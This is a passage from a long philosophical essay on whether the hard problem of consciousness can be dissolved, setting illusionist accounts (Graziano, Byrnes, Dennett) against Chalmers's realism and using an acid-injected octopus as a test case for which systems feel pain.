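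Some of this can be tested. A picture that flashes too briefly for a person to see can still draw her attention. If awareness is the brain's model of attention, the model has missed this shift, and she should control her attention less well. Graziano and his colleagues have reported results of this kind, which support the idea that the brain has such a model and uses it. But these results can't show that the model is all there is to experience, because someone who believes in a further property could expect them too.

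Graziano also needs to explain why a model that leaves out neurons would lead people to insist that their experience could not be made of them. Leaving something out of a model is different from denying it. A road map contains nothing about tarmac, but nobody who reads one concludes that roads have no surface. Perhaps when a philosopher presses people for an answer, "not physical" is the nearest description they can find. That is a guess about psychology and would need testing.

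Muehlhauser and the programmer Buck Shlegeris wrote a toy program whose outputs, read very generously, resemble people's remarks about experience. Nobody thinks the program is conscious. This causes some difficulty for the fourth line of the argument, because if being conscious is only a matter of having the processes behind the remarks, a small program might count as conscious. A defender can say that human remarks come from a much richer set of processes, which also guide attention and drive us to escape from injury. She then has to say how much of that set a system needs to be conscious.

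### Byrnes on awareness and the will

Steven Byrnes applied the same method to consciousness and free will in his 2024 series *Intuitive Self-Models*. *Practically-A-Book Review* introduces him as a physicist, AI researcher and amateur neuroscientist. He learned a good deal from Graziano, but in his account the brain acquires a model of itself by learning to predict.

Byrnes begins with an animation of a spinning dancer. The screen shows a flat, changing silhouette, but people see a solid figure turning one way or the other. He takes this to show that we experience the model our brain has settled on, whether or not it matches what is there.

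He thinks that the cortex is constantly learning to predict what will come next, including which of its own ideas will become active. A baby who often sees cars learns to expect them when she looks at a street. Later, the idea of a car may also come to mind because she feels like going for a drive or is worried about the brakes. Her brain can't predict this from what is in the street, so it has to model what is going on inside itself.

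The cortex has a limited capacity, so a person can't read a health insurance document and ponder the meaning of life at the same moment. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain models this limit as a container that can hold any thought, but only one at a time, and that this container is what we call awareness. On this view, thinking "the apple is on my mind" differs from thinking about the apple because, in the first thought, the apple appears inside the container.

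The container model is roughly right about the cortex, but it fails over short times. Suppose someone takes 0.4 seconds to say the word "smile". For about the first 0.15 seconds, several interpretations are still active in the listener's brain, and by 0.3 seconds it has settled on "smile". If we ask her straight afterwards, she will say that the first thing she heard was the beginning of "smile". Her brain has one history of which interpretations were active at each moment and another of what it later concluded had been happening. The container model has only one stream of experience, so it merges the two histories. The question "What was she really experiencing at 0.1 seconds?" has two good answers, one for each history, and Byrnes thinks no fact makes either one the real answer. This is a small example of dissolving a question about experience by explaining why we ask it.

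Byrnes extends the account to decisions. When the action of standing up appears in the container and the person then stands up, she interprets the first event as an intention and the second as carrying it out. Most people's models also include something that forms the intentions. Byrnes calls it the Active Self in *Intuitive self-models 3. The Homunculus*, and compares the idea to a film in which a tiny alien sits inside a man's head and operates him. He thinks our intuitions about free will come from this idea of an Active Self. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, he writes that these intuitions have "precious little relation to real psychology or neuroscience".

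Byrnes explains both beliefs by the same method but reaches different verdicts on them. In his view, the idea of awareness is like the belief about the socks, because it corresponds fairly well to something in the cortex. The idea of an Active Self is closer to the mirage.

### Has Byrnes explained what people say?

One reader of the series agreed that explaining why people talk about consciousness would solve the whole problem, but objected that Byrnes had explained only the broad features of what people report, such as that thoughts come one at a time and can be remembered. The reader could imagine people who had the same stream of thoughts but never claimed to be conscious, and others who claimed to be conscious but described it quite differently. If so, explaining the stream of thoughts doesn't explain why people claim to be conscious.

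The reader's main example was vision. People say they see a continuous picture of the room, with shape and depth, which may be beautiful or ugly, rather than merely that they receive information about the room. Patients with blindsight, which usually follows damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they can often guess correctly that something moved there. A causal account should explain why people describe one case as seeing and the other as a hunch.

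Byrnes replied much as Yudkowsky did about bleggs, but used the example of a carrot and its shape, colour and taste. For the same reason, he gives little weight to what people can imagine about consciousness without its usual features. He suggested that in blindsight the information reaches a different part of the cortex, whose different connections produce different reactions and reports. He also pointed out that people see less than they think. Vision is blurred and poor in colour away from the centre, but we don't notice because anything we turn to look at becomes sharp, just as the refrigerator light is on whenever we open the door.

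The reader answered with a story about a botanist who needs plants for a field. A chemist, who has never seen any plant except a carrot, gives him a plastic carrot with the right shape, colour, texture and taste. The botanist says it isn't a plant because it won't grow. Growth is the property that matters, though the chemist thinks the botanist is fussing over an obscure one.

The reader seems to be right that the account is unfinished. If two kinds of information go to different parts of the cortex, we can expect the reports to differ, but we still don't know why one of them should be a report of a picture. A better causal explanation could fill that gap. The reader did not think that no account of the reports could ever be enough. Someone who does think so has no test to offer like the botanist's, who could say what the plastic carrot would fail to do.

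The same reader doubted that free will and consciousness belong together. The reader expected people who meditate a great deal to be less inclined than others to believe in free will but more inclined to think consciousness is real, though the reader knew of no survey that had checked this. Byrnes thought his account allowed for this difference, because meditators still have a cortex in which some patterns are active and others are not, so the idea of awareness would still describe something.

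The reader also questioned the claim that we could never have evidence for a further property. If a thousand people took a drug that made them see ghosts, and the brightness of the ghosts they described was exactly proportional to the ghosts' height, it would be hard to believe that each brain was just making them up. Similarly, a simple mathematical structure in people's experience might suggest that experience is something basic in nature. Nobody has found such a structure, and it is unclear how anyone would measure it, but the possibility means that the third premise could be false.

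Byrnes did not draw the argument's conclusion himself. He placed phenomenal consciousness outside the scope of his series and said he still found the hard problem confusing. He compared it with Stephen Hawking's question of what "breathes fire into the equations" of physics and makes a universe for them to describe. Even if an illusionist could explain every observation anyone could make, including why Byrnes was writing that paragraph, Byrnes would still be tempted to ask a question of this kind. He proposed calling it "the impossible problem", since no experiment or introspection could help with it.

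### Aaronson's test

Any such account has to pass Aaronson's test: a theorist may not both deny that anything is left to explain and claim to have explained it. A commenter on his post suggested Dennett as a counterexample and mentioned Dennett's fable of the two black boxes. In the fable, a wire connects a box with two buttons to a box with a red light and a green light. The first button turns on the red light, and the second turns on the green. Scientists can follow every signal through the circuits and explain each flash, but the messages on the wire keep changing, and the scientists can't see what all the messages that produce a red light have in common. In fact, the first button sends a true statement, the second sends a false one, and the other box checks each statement against its own store of facts.

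The fable shows that someone could explain every event in a brain and still miss an important pattern. The "full account" in the second premise must therefore include descriptions at the level of beliefs and models, as well as a list of which neurons fired. But such a pattern is not something extra alongside the circuits, so the fable doesn't conflict with Aaronson's rule. Aaronson told the commenter that Dennett's position was "perfectly consistent".

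Byrnes passes the test because he doesn't claim to explain phenomenal consciousness. The subtitle of Graziano's book *Rethinking Consciousness* (2019) describes it as a scientific theory of subjective experience. The squirrel story suggests that he means a theory of why people believe they have subjective experience, in which case he passes too. He would fail if he claimed to have shown how the brain produces subjective experience, because his theory gives us no reason to believe that it exists.

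### The octopus again

For the octopus with acid in its arm, both accounts replace "did it hurt?" with several questions that biologists could investigate.

Under Graziano's theory, we would look first at attention. An octopus has more neurons in its arms than in its central brain, so an arm may be able to do a good deal by itself. The grooming alone therefore doesn't show that the injury took over the whole animal's attention. Learning to avoid the chamber is better evidence that it did.

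We would then want to know whether the octopus has a model of its attention. An experimenter might give it a jar to open, with a crab inside and a distracting moving object nearby. If the octopus regularly blocked its view of the object before starting on the jar, and did the same with new kinds of distraction, that would be some evidence that it could predict where its attention would go. The experimenter would have to check that it didn't also block its view of such objects when there was no jar to open, in case it simply disliked them.

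On Byrnes's account, we would ask whether the octopus's brain learns by prediction and has learned to predict itself. He thinks it reasonable to presume that octopuses learn by prediction. He has also said that an animal that learns this way and acts on its own initiative has a reason to build some model of itself, though the model need not be like ours. If an octopus's arms can deal with several things at once, its brain might not need the idea of a container that holds one thought at a time.

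Suppose biologists eventually answer all of this. They find that the acid did capture the attention of the central brain, that the octopus can predict its own distractions, and that its model contains nothing like a single inner self or a private quality of pain. If someone then asks whether the acid hurt the octopus, a defender of the argument will say that we already know the answer to everything the question could be about. On this view, it is like asking whether the blue egg is really a blegg after the worker has checked it for vanadium. We only have to decide whether to use the word "pain" for what happened in this animal, as biologists decide whether to call a virus alive.

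The decision may be important, because this octopus has only part of what produces our own talk about consciousness. It has the attention that our models describe, but it lacks much of the model that makes us describe attention as we do. Graziano would count the model as what matters for consciousness. Someone deciding whether to go on injecting octopuses with acid might reasonably care more about how much the injury occupies the animal and about its efforts to get away, since it is hard to see why these should matter less in a creature that has no idea of an inner self. She can learn from a causal account which processes are present, but not which of them to care about.

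Many people who heard all the findings would still feel that they had not learned whether it hurt. By Yudkowsky's strict standard, the question is not dissolved for them. Most illusionists do not expect the feeling to go away. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal after we measure them, and Graziano's patient might still feel the squirrel after someone explained it to him. Illusionists therefore have to set a lower standard than Yudkowsky's and accept that a question can be empty even if it still seems open.

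## The view that experience is not like free will

Realists about consciousness think the question about the octopus still seems open because it is open. They believe that experience exists as it seems to, and that we are not merely disposed to believe in it. A realist can accept the whole account of free will, including the example of the chess program that truthfully reports a move it could have made, and still expect the same method to fail for pain.

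### When the seeming is what puzzles us

A woman choosing between tea and coffee feels that both are open to her. Suppose she learns that earlier causes had already settled her choice. If she thought the choice had no sufficient cause, she was wrong. Choosing will still feel the same to her tomorrow, but she can't point to anything in her deliberation that the causal account leaves out.

Pain seems different from free will. If someone's ankle feels sore, she is in pain, even if a doctor finds nothing wrong with it. She can seem to have an injury without having one, but it is hard to see how she could seem to be in pain without being in pain. It seems she would still be hurting even if we called the pain an illusion.

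Chalmers is a realist about consciousness and finds illusionism hard to believe, but he sees no contradiction in it. Some philosophers do, because they think an illusion is already an experience. But people can wrongly believe that they see a whole room in sharp detail without experiencing sharpness at its edges. They only have to judge, falsely, that they do. An illusionist can extend this to all experience and say that people judge that they feel things when they don't.

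The reply commits the illusionist to a more extreme position than anyone needed for free will. Vargas could remove the conflict with determinism by dropping the part of our ordinary idea of free will that we have no reason to believe in. An illusionist can similarly say that consciousness exists but, contrary to how it seems, is physical or possible to describe. Chalmers calls this weak illusionism and thinks some version of it is almost certainly true. But it does little to solve the hard problem, which arises from the fact that there is something it is like to be us. Someone who no longer believes that pain is non-physical can still ask why these brain processes hurt. To remove this question, an illusionist has to deny that there is anything it is like to be anyone, which is strong illusionism.

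She could instead define consciousness as whatever causes our reports about it, and say that it plainly exists in this sense. Chalmers counts this as strong illusionism too, because our ordinary idea of pain is not of something that causes reports. He seems to be right about the ordinary idea. If people had always thought of pain that way, nobody would have been puzzled that a mechanism could produce it.

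### Dennett's vitalist

An illusionist will answer that the hurting is nothing more than what the pain makes a person do, want and notice. Dennett (1996) defended this view in *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* by comparing consciousness with life. He imagined a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair are the easy problems, and that the hard problem is life itself. The vitalist says he can imagine something that does all of these things and still isn't alive. Dennett thinks the vitalist is wrong about what he can imagine, and that Chalmers has to show he isn't making the same mistake.

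Dennett also invented a neuroscientist called Crock, who studies the visual system but puts off perception until later. According to Dennett, brain scientists once worked this way. They treated vision like television, in which the eyes send a picture to a screen in the middle of the brain and understanding starts after that. But the analysis begins in the retina, so a scientist who has described every stage has no perception left to explain. Dennett expects the redness of red to disappear as a separate problem in the same way, provided scientists break it into its working parts from the start.

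In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers replied that Dennett had to imagine his vitalist because no real vitalist accepted that a physical system could do what living things do and still asked why it was alive.

Chalmers gave a similar answer about heat and light. The molecular theory explains how heat expands metals and spreads from one substance to another. It doesn't explain the sensation of hotness, but physicists could reasonably leave that for later. The philosopher Paul Churchland imagined a nineteenth-century thinker who insists that physics leaves out light itself, and who describes a universe physically just like ours in which everything is dark. Chalmers points out that we can make sense of such a universe only if we suppose that nobody in it experiences seeing. In both examples, the physical theory seems to leave out an experience, which a theory of consciousness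 can't leave for later.

This is a good answer to the examples, though the history matters less than Chalmers suggests. Dennett can use an imaginary vitalist, because an argument can be bad even if nobody ever made it. He can fairly ask why the argument is good when it is about consciousness if it would be bad when it is about life. Chalmers answers that consciousness involves something to explain besides functions, and Dennett complains that this only rewords the claim.

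Dennett looked for the extra thing in his own mind. He found delight and dismay, sinking feelings, an inability to keep more than a few items in mind, and an ability to be moved to tears by the memory of a loved one's death. He considers all of these to be functions, or dispositions to perform them. If he subtracts them, he says, nothing remains except "a weird conviction (in some people)" that there is a residue. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) later turned this into a research programme, proposing that scientists ask "then what happens?" whenever something reaches consciousness. He expected the answers to dissolve the hard problem.

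Chalmers found Dennett's list incomplete because it left out what is most obvious to him when he looks inward, the felt emotion and the visual field. He also borrowed an objection to Dennett's subtraction from Gregg Rosenberg. A colour has hue, saturation and brightness. If we take away the hue, perhaps nothing worth calling a colour remains, but it doesn't follow that a colour is only its hue.

Anyone can try to imagine the pain of a sore ankle without the limp, the wish for it to stop, the way it interrupts other thoughts, and the memory of it afterwards. Some people will say that a faint throbbing quality is left, and others will say they no longer know what they are meant to imagine. I don't think this exercise can settle the question, because people who disagree about consciousness also disagree about the result.

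Dennett also objected to Chalmers's suggestion that experience might be a basic feature of the world, like mass or charge. Physicists accepted charge because they had independent evidence for it, and Dennett wanted the same for experience. Otherwise, he said, we might as well add cuteness to physics, on the grounds that some things are just plain cute. Chalmers replied that experience is itself one of the things we need to explain, not something he had introduced to explain something else. With cuteness, he said, we need to explain only how cute people look and behave, and how we experience and judge them. He conceded that his own arguments take the existence of consciousness for granted, in a sense that Dennett rejects.

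Some critics think the distinction fails even on Chalmers's terms. Baetu (2023), in *The Problem of Hard and Easy Problems*, tested Chalmers's criteria for separating consciousness from everything else that life scientists study. One criterion is that biologists can define phenomena other than consciousness by their functions, meaning by what they cause. Baetu's counterexample is the redness of sunburnt skin. The redness probably does nothing for the body, since it is a side effect of increased blood flow, but nobody thinks it poses a hard problem.

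The example shows that "not a function" is too broad a description of what makes experience puzzling. A realist can narrow it by pointing out that once we know where the blood is and which light it reflects, all that is left to know about its redness is how it looks to someone, which is an experience. Her argument then depends on experience being a special kind of thing to explain, and she needs to say how she knows that it exists.

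### Knowing without inferring

She answers that she is acquainted with it. Philosophers use "acquainted" to mean directly aware of something, without inferring that it exists. She doesn't infer from her limp that her ankle hurts, the way she infers from ice on the windscreen that there was a frost.

On this view, the idea of free will was always partly a theory. A person choosing between tea and coffee may be directly aware of considering both and of not having decided. She may also believe that no earlier cause had settled her decision, but she could hardly observe the absence of every such cause in her own brain. An account of planning can therefore reject that belief without denying anything she observed.

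Chalmers adds a reason why other cases of reduction are a poor guide to consciousness. When we study objects outside us, we observe only their structure and function, so we have no grounds for believing in anything more. If octopus hearts had a further property that affected nothing, we could never find out. He thinks consciousness is the only case where we have access to something beyond structure and function, because we don't observe it from a distance.

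Illusionists regard acquaintance as one more belief to explain. If Graziano's attention schema theory is right, for example, we should expect people to insist that they know their experience directly. We also know that people can be wrong about their own experience. Chase, the coffee taster, could not tell whether the taste or his memory of it had changed.

A realist can accept the mistake about the coffee. She can be directly aware of a taste today without knowing how it compares with a taste from years ago, or what it consists of. She claims only to know that there is a taste. Yudkowsky raised a more serious difficulty for her, which is that a zombie twin would make the same claim. If her acquaintance with the taste has no effect on what she says about it, we may wonder why we should believe her.

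### The debunking argument

Chalmers turned this worry into an argument against his own side:

1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If beliefs have an explanation that is independent of what they are about, we are not justified in holding them.
3. So we are not justified in our beliefs about consciousness.

Philosophers have argued in the same way that belief in God and moral beliefs could be true only by luck. A man who reads the time from a stopped clock may believe correctly that it is noon, but once he learns that the clock has stopped, he should check another one. Consciousness could exist even if the conclusion is true, but someone who accepted the conclusion would have little reason to go on believing that it does.

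We don't yet have the explanation that the first premise requires. Saying that the brain has a model of itself isn't enough, because people also have access to their own beliefs, such as the belief that Canberra is in Australia, and rarely find those mysterious in the same way. Some philosophers suggest that we recognise our experiences without being able to say how, as a person might learn to recognise a kind of cactus. Chalmers objects that nobody feels that a cactus couldn't be physical. A successful account would have to explain why pains and colours puzzle people when beliefs and cacti don't. But Chalmers expects that there is such an account, and he doesn't base his reply on the lack of one.

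Chalmers argues that a causal account that never mentions consciousness would leave part of a person's belief about her experience unexplained. Suppose a woman attends to the soreness in her ankle and thinks, "It feels like *this*." On his view, the soreness is part of that thought, roughly as a sample of cloth can be part of an order for more of it. Her zombie twin would have a thought with the same effects, but not the same thought. The causal account could explain why she tends to say that she has something special and hard to describe, but it would not fully explain her belief about the soreness, which is the belief that needs to be justified.

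Chalmers argues against the second premise, that such an explanation would leave us without justification, by appealing to acquaintance. If the woman is directly aware of the soreness, that awareness justifies her belief, and the belief's causal history doesn't matter unless it interferes with the awareness. This treats beliefs about consciousness differently from most other beliefs. A realist has to accept that the woman's justification comes from something that need not affect what she goes on to think or say.

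He also uses beliefs about tables to question the word "independent". Scientists could explain a man's belief that there is a table in front of him by describing only his brain. The same brain events could have occurred without a table, for instance if someone had stimulated his brain. But if a table did cause them, there is nothing wrong with his belief. A physicist could also explain the belief by describing particles, without using the word "table", even though some of those particles make up the table.

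A causal explanation of our talk about consciousness threatens our belief that we are conscious only if consciousness plays no part in the events the explanation describes, either by causing them or by being what they consist of. The explanation wouldn't show that consciousness plays no part. We can describe a brain's computation without mentioning the neurons that carry it out. Chalmers thinks the most promising view for a realist is that consciousness similarly realises the process that leads us to talk about it.

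As Chalmers told Yudkowsky, something else might perform the function of consciousness in a zombie. Baetu describes a parallel in genetics, where removing a gene sometimes has no visible effect because a second gene takes over its function. The first gene still had that function before it was removed.

An illusionist will ask what reason we have to think that consciousness carries out the process that produces our conviction that we are conscious. We have plenty of evidence for neurons apart from any theory of computation, since surgeons can see and stimulate them. For consciousness in this sense, the evidence is the conviction itself, which the causal account explains no matter what carries out the process. The realist has shown how her belief could be more than lucky, but to show that it is, she has to appeal to acquaintance again.

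Chalmers admits to some discomfort here, and he states it as a second argument. Suppose we can explain our intuitions about consciousness independently of consciousness. Then if the intuitions are correct, it is a coincidence that they are. But it surely isn't a coincidence, so they are not correct. This argument concerns our tendency to say and judge things, which a zombie would share, rather than justification. The replies about the soreness inside the thought and about acquaintance therefore don't help against it.

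One response is that laws of nature connect certain brain processes with experience, so that in our world the intuitions are reliably true. But then it seems lucky that we have those laws. Under others, the same processes might occur without experience, or with pleasure when we say we are in pain. Hedda Hassel Mørch has proposed a closer connection, on which experiences are causal powers by their nature. It might be in the nature of pain, for example, to make a creature try to escape from it. If nothing else could produce this behavior, it would be no coincidence that creatures that behave this way are in pain. The proposal would remove the luck, but the realist would have to give up the idea that something without experience could work exactly as we do.

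### Is pain more certain than any argument?

When G. E. Moore wanted to prove that there is an external world, he held up his hands. He thought he could be more certain that he had hands than of any philosophical premise that implied he had none. Chalmers argues in a similar way that strong illusionism is false, because people sometimes feel pain, and if strong illusionism were true, nobody would.

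An illusionist may say that people do feel pain, as long as this means that their brains register damage and respond to it. Chalmers replies that this is not the sense in which it is obvious that people feel pain. He thinks a consistent strong illusionist should deny that anyone feels pain and admit that she is denying something that seems undeniable.

The illusionist can then point out that her theory predicts the realist's reaction. If the brain misrepresents its own workings in the way she thinks, people will find it obvious that they feel pain and will refuse to believe her. Chalmers accepts the prediction, but says that his evidence is the pain itself, not the fact that he finds it obvious. She doesn't accept the pain as evidence, and the disagreement can continue indefinitely. Chalmers concedes that an outsider might well sympathise with her against what he calls the realist's "foot-stamping".

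*How can you be so sure?* (2022) challenges the argument's starting premise, the one about feeling pain. It accepts that many people would reject illusionism even if they thought it coherent and well supported, but argues that the premise can't have the kind of support that would justify doing so. An illusionist could add that Moore could see and touch his hands and ask someone else to look, whereas for pain as a private quality we have only introspection, whose reliability here is what's in dispute.

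I think the Moorean argument is a reasonable explanation of why someone remains a realist. Every argument needs a starting premise, and few people are as sure of a theory of justification as they are that a burn hurts. The argument is weaker as a way to persuade others, because "pain" can mean either the damage-avoiding state that everyone accepts or the quality that only realists accept, and people may be certain of the first rather than the second.

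A similar argument for undetermined choice would have a more obvious weakness. We are certain that we consider several options and then take one, but compatibilists agree with that. They deny, or say we can do without, the further claim that earlier causes don't determine which option we take, and nobody was ever certain of that in the same way.

### Do other people find it obvious?

Chalmers says that in informal surveys the large majority of people thought that something more than functions needed explaining, "even at Tufts", where Dennett taught. But according to the blog post *Regular people*, Frankish and the philosopher Peter Carruthers often have to work to convince their students that there is a hard problem. These reports are not strong evidence, because a teacher can easily explain the problem in a way that favours one answer.

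In 2010, Sytsma and Machery asked philosophers and non-philosophers whether a robot could see red or feel pain. Most philosophers said it could do neither. The non-philosophers also tended to deny that it could feel pain, but they generally agreed that it could see red. If they had been thinking about whether there was anything it was like to be the robot, we would expect them to have treated the two cases alike. Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, reports that the leading interpretation of such results is that people without academic training don't notice the phenomenal side of consciousness.

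Chalmers suggests another explanation, that "see" can simply mean "detect", as when a supermarket door sees customers. Researchers later asked whether the robot "experiences" red, but the philosopher Michelle Liu argues that people may have taken this to mean only that the robot undergoes something. The post *Do regular people see a hard problem of consciousness?* summarises her argument and describes work by Kevin Reuter, who notes that English has no everyday word for what philosophers mean by consciousness, which makes it difficult to ask about.

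Díaz, in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, avoided the word "consciousness" and asked about pain. He gave 58 people, recruited online, two short texts. One said that every experience of pain involves activity in a particular part of the brain, and that the activity's exact location determines whether the pain feels throbbing or stabbing. The other said that water is made of H2O and that the type of oxygen in it affects its freezing point. Participants then rated, from 1 to 6, how strongly they agreed that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain and that the feeling of pain "is just" that activity. They also rated matching statements about water.

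If people thought pain was special, they should have agreed less with the statements about pain than with those about water. The average rating for full explanation was 4.38 in both cases. For the "is just" statements, it was 4.33 for pain and 4.59 for water, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For pain, 81% of people gave full explanation a rating above 3, and 79% did the same for the claim that the feeling is just brain activity.

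The text may have led people towards these answers by telling them that brain activity determines how a pain feels. Díaz therefore repeated the study with 64 new participants. Some read the full text, some read only its first paragraph, and some read nothing. The amount they read made no detectable difference, and 81% and 77% again gave ratings above 3. But this time people agreed more about water than about pain, and the gap looked larger among those who had read less. With about 21 people per group on average, the study could have missed a modest effect. In a further study, Díaz tried to provoke doubts by calling pain subjective and saying that its relation to the brain was controversial. From four studies, he concluded that few people have the intuition that experience is irreducible, and that those who do get it from factors unrelated to the nature of consciousness.

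These results count against the claim that the hard problem is obvious to nearly everyone, but they are weaker evidence about what people feel before they have thought about it. A participant might agree that a pain could be brain activity because he trusts neuroscientists, yet still find the idea strange. Similarly, some philosophers apparently find the zombie story intuitive but reject its conclusion. In a survey that Chalmers cites, 56% of philosophers accepted physicalism about the mind, and 36% said that zombies are conceivable but not possible.

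Gottlieb and Lombrozo, however, asked people whether science would one day fully explain various phenomena, and found that the more a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less people expected this. But Sytsma and Ozdemir noticed that average agreement was still above the midpoint for most of the items, so people may think consciousness is harder to explain than digestion without thinking that science can't explain it.

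Wording can also affect how people respond to philosophers' favourite examples. *Zombie Intuitions* reports that people respond differently when a story describes a "zombie" rather than a "duplicate", apparently because of the usual associations of the word "zombie". This is a reason to be cautious about the zombie argument, but it doesn't affect the Moorean argument, which mentions only pain.

Irvine, in a commentary on Chalmers's paper, says that there is very little evidence about whether these intuitions are universal. Until there is more, neither side can rely on them much. Realists have a weaker claim to be defending common sense. But Díaz's participants were not illusionists either, since someone who says that water is just H2O doesn't deny that there is water. Many illusionists trace the intuition to a model that every human brain is supposed to have. If the intuition is rare, they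 would need to explain why the model gives philosophers the intuition more often than other people.

### What each side would have to show

A realist needs to show that consciousness is connected to the processes behind our talk about it, so that the talk isn't true by luck. Chalmers would like an explanation of why those processes are by their nature grounded in consciousness. An octopus doesn't talk or philosophise, so in its case the realist would also have to connect consciousness to something it shares with us, such as the way an injury takes over behaviour. If only felt pain could do that, the octopus's grooming and its avoidance of the chamber would be much stronger evidence that it feels pain than they are now.

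An illusionist needs a causal account detailed enough to predict which states will seem mysterious, and to whom. She also needs a reason to distrust introspection about pain that doesn't already assume illusionism. It would help if her account predicted mistakes we could check, like the belief that we see a whole room sharply, and if the conviction that pain has a private quality came from the same source as those mistakes.

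Chalmers also wants her to explain how a mind without experience could be like *this*, and he thinks an account of reactions and judgements leaves that out. She will say no one could meet this demand, because meeting it would require there to be a "this" beyond how things are represented in the brain. Nobody had to ask for so much with free will, because anyone who understood the planner could look back at their own choice between tea and coffee and recognise everything in it.

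## The view that the question stands whatever one thinks of the hard problem

In *The Nature of Subjective Experience* (2026), Tony Sobrado tells the philosopher Brian McLaughlin that we can think of the hard problem in two ways that "essentially overlap". We can ask why a brain gives rise to experience, or why some physical things, like brains, are conscious when others, like rocks, are not. Illusionists and realists often treat the two questions as one too. Illusionists expect the question of whether an octopus is conscious to disappear along with the hard problem, and realists expect both to remain.

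Chalmers thinks we can separate the question of which systems are conscious from the question of why there is any experience at all. Doctors knew for decades that aspirin relieved pain before anyone knew how, and we might similarly answer the first question without answering the second. But doctors could ask their patients whether the pain had gone, while asking a system whether it is conscious may not settle the matter.

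### What should the theory get right?

Aaronson wanted a theory of consciousness to agree with common sense. It should imply that most humans are conscious, that dogs and horses are conscious to a lesser degree, and that rocks, livers and colonies of bacteria are barely conscious or not conscious at all. It should also imply that a room full of people has no mind beyond those of the people in it. He insisted on this agreement because he could see almost no other way to test such a theory.

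In a May 2014 comment on Aaronson's post, Chalmers pointed out that a theory could match our intuitions without being correct. Many societies once thought only humans were conscious, and a theory designed to match their intuitions would have left out dogs. He thought scientists and philosophers should want the correct theory and treat intuitions only as a possible guide to it.

He also distinguished a theory of which systems are conscious from a theory of which states of consciousness they have. Even if we knew for certain that octopuses are conscious, we wouldn't know whether the acid hurt, because an octopus might see and taste things but feel nothing when something injures its arm. A theory that only covered whether a creature is conscious would also fail to distinguish one that can only see from one that can only hear.

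The two distinctions give four possible aims:

| | Which systems are conscious | Which states of consciousness they have |
|---|---|---|
| **Match our intuitions** | Agree with us that dogs are conscious and rocks are not | Agree with us about what a dog feels |
| **Be correct** | Find out whether octopuses are conscious | Find out whether the acid hurt, and how it felt |

Chalmers preferred the last of these. He wanted a principle, which we can call a function F, that assigns a state of consciousness, possibly none, to every physical state. If p is the complete physical state of a woman smelling coffee, F(p) is her experience of the smell. If p is the state of a rock, F(p) is presumably nothing. A theory that gave only the amount of consciousness in each system, as integrated information theory does on Chalmers's reading, would be a partial answer.

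People who disagree about the hard problem can look for the same F. Chalmers would regard it as a fundamental law of nature connecting two different things, a physical state and an experience. A reductionist would say that each experience on the list is the physical state next to it. Neither has to explain why the smell of coffee exists to find out which systems experience it. Chalmers thought anyone who accepts that consciousness is real should accept that there are facts about who has it, even if we never discover them.

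### Could a bag of potato chips be conscious?

Aaronson was not sure that a theory could be correct if it contradicted common sense in the clear cases. If the world's thousand wisest people assured him that a bag of potato chips was more conscious than he was, he would conclude that they meant something else by "conscious". When another reader complained that quantum mechanics and relativity are unintuitive too, Aaronson replied that both agree with the older physics in the familiar cases where it worked.

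A commenter, Peli Grietzer, then described a theory that might change his mind. Suppose scientists had a simple theory that let them work out exactly what a person was experiencing from her neural activity. They could infer that she was smelling roses, for example, and she would confirm it. If the same theory also assigned experiences to bags of potato chips, we would have some reason to believe that the bags had them.

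Aaronson agreed that this would be evidence but thought such a theory was nearly impossible. To calculate that a system was thinking about roses, we would need a mathematical description of the idea of a rose, and it is hard to see how to get one except from the brains we are trying to explain. Grietzer thought scientists could start with the similarities between experiences, test their predictions with drugs and brain stimulation, and generalise from there.

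Aaronson's concession is important because it means that "correct" can differ from "intuitive" even in a clear case. But all the evidence for Grietzer's theory would come from creatures that can tell us what they experience. Physicists also apply their equations to places they can't visit, such as the inside of a star, but they can check the results against light and other particles from the star. We would have no similar way to check the theory's result for the potato chips.

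### What we would say if we knew everything else

Another commenter, Alex Mennen, objected that Chalmers could ask for a correct theory only if the word "consciousness" refers to something definite, as it would if God had given souls to some systems and not to others. Mennen suggested an aim between matching our intuitions and being correct. Mennen thought the theory should predict what our intuitions about a system would be if we understood the system in detail and had thought enough about what we mean by consciousness.

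This version allows for mistakes. A child watching a ventriloquist may think the puppet is aware of her, but she would presumably change her mind after looking inside it. An adult who thinks of octopuses as slimy machines might change his mind after studying how they learn.

Someone who expects the question about consciousness to dissolve has a good reason to prefer Mennen's version. It is a question about people, so it could have an answer even if there is no further fact about the octopus. Mazor's alien would be well placed to answer it. Because the alien can trace everything people say about consciousness to its causes, it could work out what they would say after reading a complete description of an octopus. If they would find that they had nothing left to ask, the alien could predict that too.

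But people might read the same description and still disagree. Mennen's version of the question refers to "our" intuitions, so in that case it would have two answers or none.

A realist will object that even fully informed people could be wrong. If someone built a working copy of a person that had no experience, people might study it thoroughly and still judge it to be conscious, and Mennen's theory would correctly predict that judgement. This matters only if there is a fact the judges could have missed, and realists and illusionists disagree about whether there is. So Mennen's version is no more neutral than Chalmers's, which assumes that consciousness is real.

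### What physicalists, dualists and panpsychists have to find out

Physicalists have to find out which physical processes make up experience. A physicalist may be sure that her own pain is some process in her brain without knowing whether the same process occurs in an octopus.

Dualists think that experience is something over and above the physical. Most of them think that, in our world, laws of nature connect experience with brains or other physical systems. They have to find out what those laws are and whether they apply to octopuses.

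Panpsychists think that the basic constituents of matter have some very simple kind of experience. Most of them think a table has conscious parts but isn't conscious itself, whereas the parts of a person somehow combine into a single mind. So they still need to know when parts combine into a conscious whole. An octopus is an awkward case because so many of its neurons are in its arms. Its parts may combine into one mind, or each arm may have its own.

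The two problems are not completely independent, since a view about why there is experience can make some answers about octopuses more likely than others. If experience is the spreading of information around a brain, for example, there will probably be borderline cases, because information can spread more or less widely. A panpsychist already believes in experience without thought, so she has less reason than others to think that consciousness requires complex thinking, though she could still hold that only systems capable of it have minds of their own. These views affect what people expect to find, but all three groups still have to investigate which systems are conscious.

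### What illusionists have to find out

Strong illusionists can easily answer the question of which systems have experience in the realist's sense, since they think none do. But they usually accept that a man with a kidney stone is in pain in some other sense, and that his pain is bad. So they still need to know which other systems can be in pain or distress, and this may seem to be the same question.

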